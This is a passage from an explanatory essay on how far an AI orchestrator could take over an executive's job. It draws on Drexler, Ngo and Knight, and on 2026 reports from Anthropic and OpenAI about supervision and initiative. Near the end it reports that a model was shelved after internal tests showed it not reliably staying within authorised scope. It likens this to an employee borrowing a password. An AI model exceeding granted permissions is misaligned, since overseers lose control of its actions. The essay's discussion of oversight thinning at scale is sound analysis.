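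Drexler expected people to keep decisions like these. He argued that in tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence or high-speed trading, a person is too slow, and whoever insists on human control will lose. Strategic decisions leave more time, have higher stakes and often lack a clear standard of success. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose among. Keeping the choice with people need not slow the response to events, because a strategy can include fast responses. His example was American nuclear strategy, which planners revise over decades but which provides for immediate retaliation. Even in a hurry, a leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct.

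Whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the choice. Drexler suggested that the system should drop only the options that are worse on the criteria people care about, and should not push for any of the rest. Suppose the orchestrator finds three plans:

- a ten-day patch with no delay
- a fourteen-day patch with a six-month delay
- a twelve-day patch with a seven-month delay

The orchestrator can safely drop the twelve-day patch, which is later and shorter-lived than the fourteen-day one. It cannot rank the other two without knowing what four extra days of wear are worth to the founder. In practice there may be a hundred plans and dozens of criteria. Few plans will then be worse than another on every count, so the orchestrator has to shorten the list in some other way. Drexler also warned that competition might favour AI advisers whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

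### When the executive can't improve on the advice

Ngo thought that competition would remove people from these decisions. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on another's way of carrying it out. He expected the separate systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others.

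For example, suppose the founder reviews every recommendation. She catches half of the bad ones and replaces them with good ones, but she also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. If the orchestrator is right 90 per cent of the time, her review raises the share of good decisions to about 93 per cent. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, her review lowers the share to about 97.5 per cent. Her review makes decisions worse overall once the orchestrator is right more than about 96 per cent of the time, and a competitor who skipped the review would then make better decisions faster.

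This assumes that a decision can be good or bad regardless of what the founder wants. That is reasonable for a question like whether the regulator will ask for another trial, but less so for whether to put affordability before profit. An orchestrator may predict the founder's answer to the second question very accurately, but whether the prediction is right depends on what she decides.

The numbers also concern her review of each decision. She could stop reviewing decisions individually and still set the goal, limit the budget and replace the orchestrator if she disliked the results, as shareholders do with a chief executive. Ngo's argument therefore applies more strongly to the hired executive than to the owner. But an owner who wants to save effort may well give the orchestrator a broad, open-ended goal, because that is the easiest kind to write.

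Drexler had already conceded part of this, writing that competition would drive people to hand over any decision that AI systems make better, taking speed and quality together. The two mainly disagree about how many strategic decisions will be like that. Drexler relied on the claim that a good decision-maker is also a good adviser, so people lose little by keeping the final choice. In the example above, the founder loses little only if she chooses among good options nearly as well as the orchestrator would. She can't go far wrong with a short list of excellent options, so she loses less under Drexler's version than in a review where she can reject the advice altogether.

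### Who bears the result

Someone still has to take the loss if the thicker coating fails, and Knight thought this determined who was really in control. He wrote that control "consists mainly of selecting some one else" to do the controlling, and traced this idea up through the levels of a factory.

A worker who tends a machine deals with small surprises all day, but the foreman can judge fairly well how the worker will cope, so the foreman answers for the choice of worker. The superintendent answers for the choice of foreman in the same way. A good superintendent may be unable to do the foreman's job, and Knight thought this was perhaps usual. At the top is a manager whom the owners have hired and left entirely free. Knight considered the hiring the responsible decision and called even this manager's work "routine", because the manager exercises judgment while others bear the consequences.

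Knight gives the example of a gambling house that pays people a weekly salary to play poker with its customers. The player decides every hand, but the house picked the player and takes the losses. An AI orchestrator would be in the player's position. It could be broadly competent and work for months unprompted, and still be an employee in Knight's sense if someone else chose it and paid for its mistakes.

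Knight argued that only someone with wealth, or with future earnings to pledge, can take on losses for other people. Later in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he added that in practice this nearly always means owning property. An AI system owns nothing, and what it earns belongs to whoever runs it. Bearing the result is therefore the hardest of the four parts of the executive's job to give to an AI system. Doing so would take something like a company with its own capital, run for profit by an AI system with nobody above it. Drexler mentioned such autonomous corporations as a case where broad understanding could create "enormous risks".

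Knight's account treats shareholders as the ones in control of a large company, which seems odd because they bear its losses but seldom have much say in who runs it. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that his treatment of this problem is not as obviously wrong as commentators have claimed. The owner of an AI orchestrator could be in a similar position. They may be unable to tell a good orchestrator from a bad one, and would then bear the losses from its mistakes without having much control over it.

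Knight thought that people judge one another's abilities largely by intuition, as they read a mood from changes in a face. Owners can't do that with a model, but they may be able to use something better, a long record of its results. Knight observed that a single success could come from good judgment or good luck, and that only a long series can distinguish the two. A poker player with no skill, who has an even chance of winning each evening, will win at least six evenings out of ten about 38 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 evenings, that player has only about a one in a thousand chance of winning 55 per cent or more.

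A chief executive might make a decision as large as the thicker coating once every few years, which is far too rarely to build up such a record. An orchestrator that worked for 1,000 companies could build one in a year, and owners might then know more about its judgment than they have ever known about an executive's. Its work would become more routine in Knight's sense, although it would be running the company. But its record would be less informative than the poker player's. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand similar decisions could all go wrong together. A decision that no company has faced before would also still have no record behind it.

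### How AI companies divide the work in 2026

AI developers now use their own models for much of their research, so their reports give some idea of which parts of the coordinator's job are shifting to AI. The evidence is strongest on initiative. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR counts the hours a skilled person would need, so this is about two working days. That is far short of a six-month redesign, and METR, rather than the model, supplied the tasks.

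In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The rise suggests that a company can hand over initiative within months while keeping supervision. It doesn't show that Claude chose which problems were worth working on. Anthropic also used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work, so outsiders might have reached a different figure. "Supervised" can mean anything from a careful check to a quick approval.

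The more there is to check, the less careful the check can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic thinks it is on a path between these, where people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

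At the lower figure, each person would be responsible for the work of 100. Someone who spent all 40 hours of a work week checking would have 24 minutes for each worker's weekly output, and at the higher figure less than two and a half minutes. Anthropic says human review of code has already become its bottleneck. This is the pressure Ngo described, and it applies first to reviewing the work. Setting direction takes far less time, so a company gains much less by giving it up.

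OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern" that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, the company wrote, "still set our research priorities". By the company's own account, then, at least one leading developer uses broadly competent AI without letting it choose the goals. At that stage, according to the trade publication Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. People may keep setting priorities because they want to or because the system can't yet do it well, and better models would remove the second reason.

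Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. A plan to give the orchestrator breadth and initiative and keep the rest for people works only if the orchestrator respects those limits, and a more capable model does not automatically do so.

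The tests don't show that the model had goals of its own. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to finish a report on time also exceeds their authority, but in pursuit of the employer's goal. The tests also don't show that the model exceeded its authority because of its breadth. Showing that would require a comparison with a narrower model given the same permissions. People at OpenAI still had the final decision on whether to release the model.
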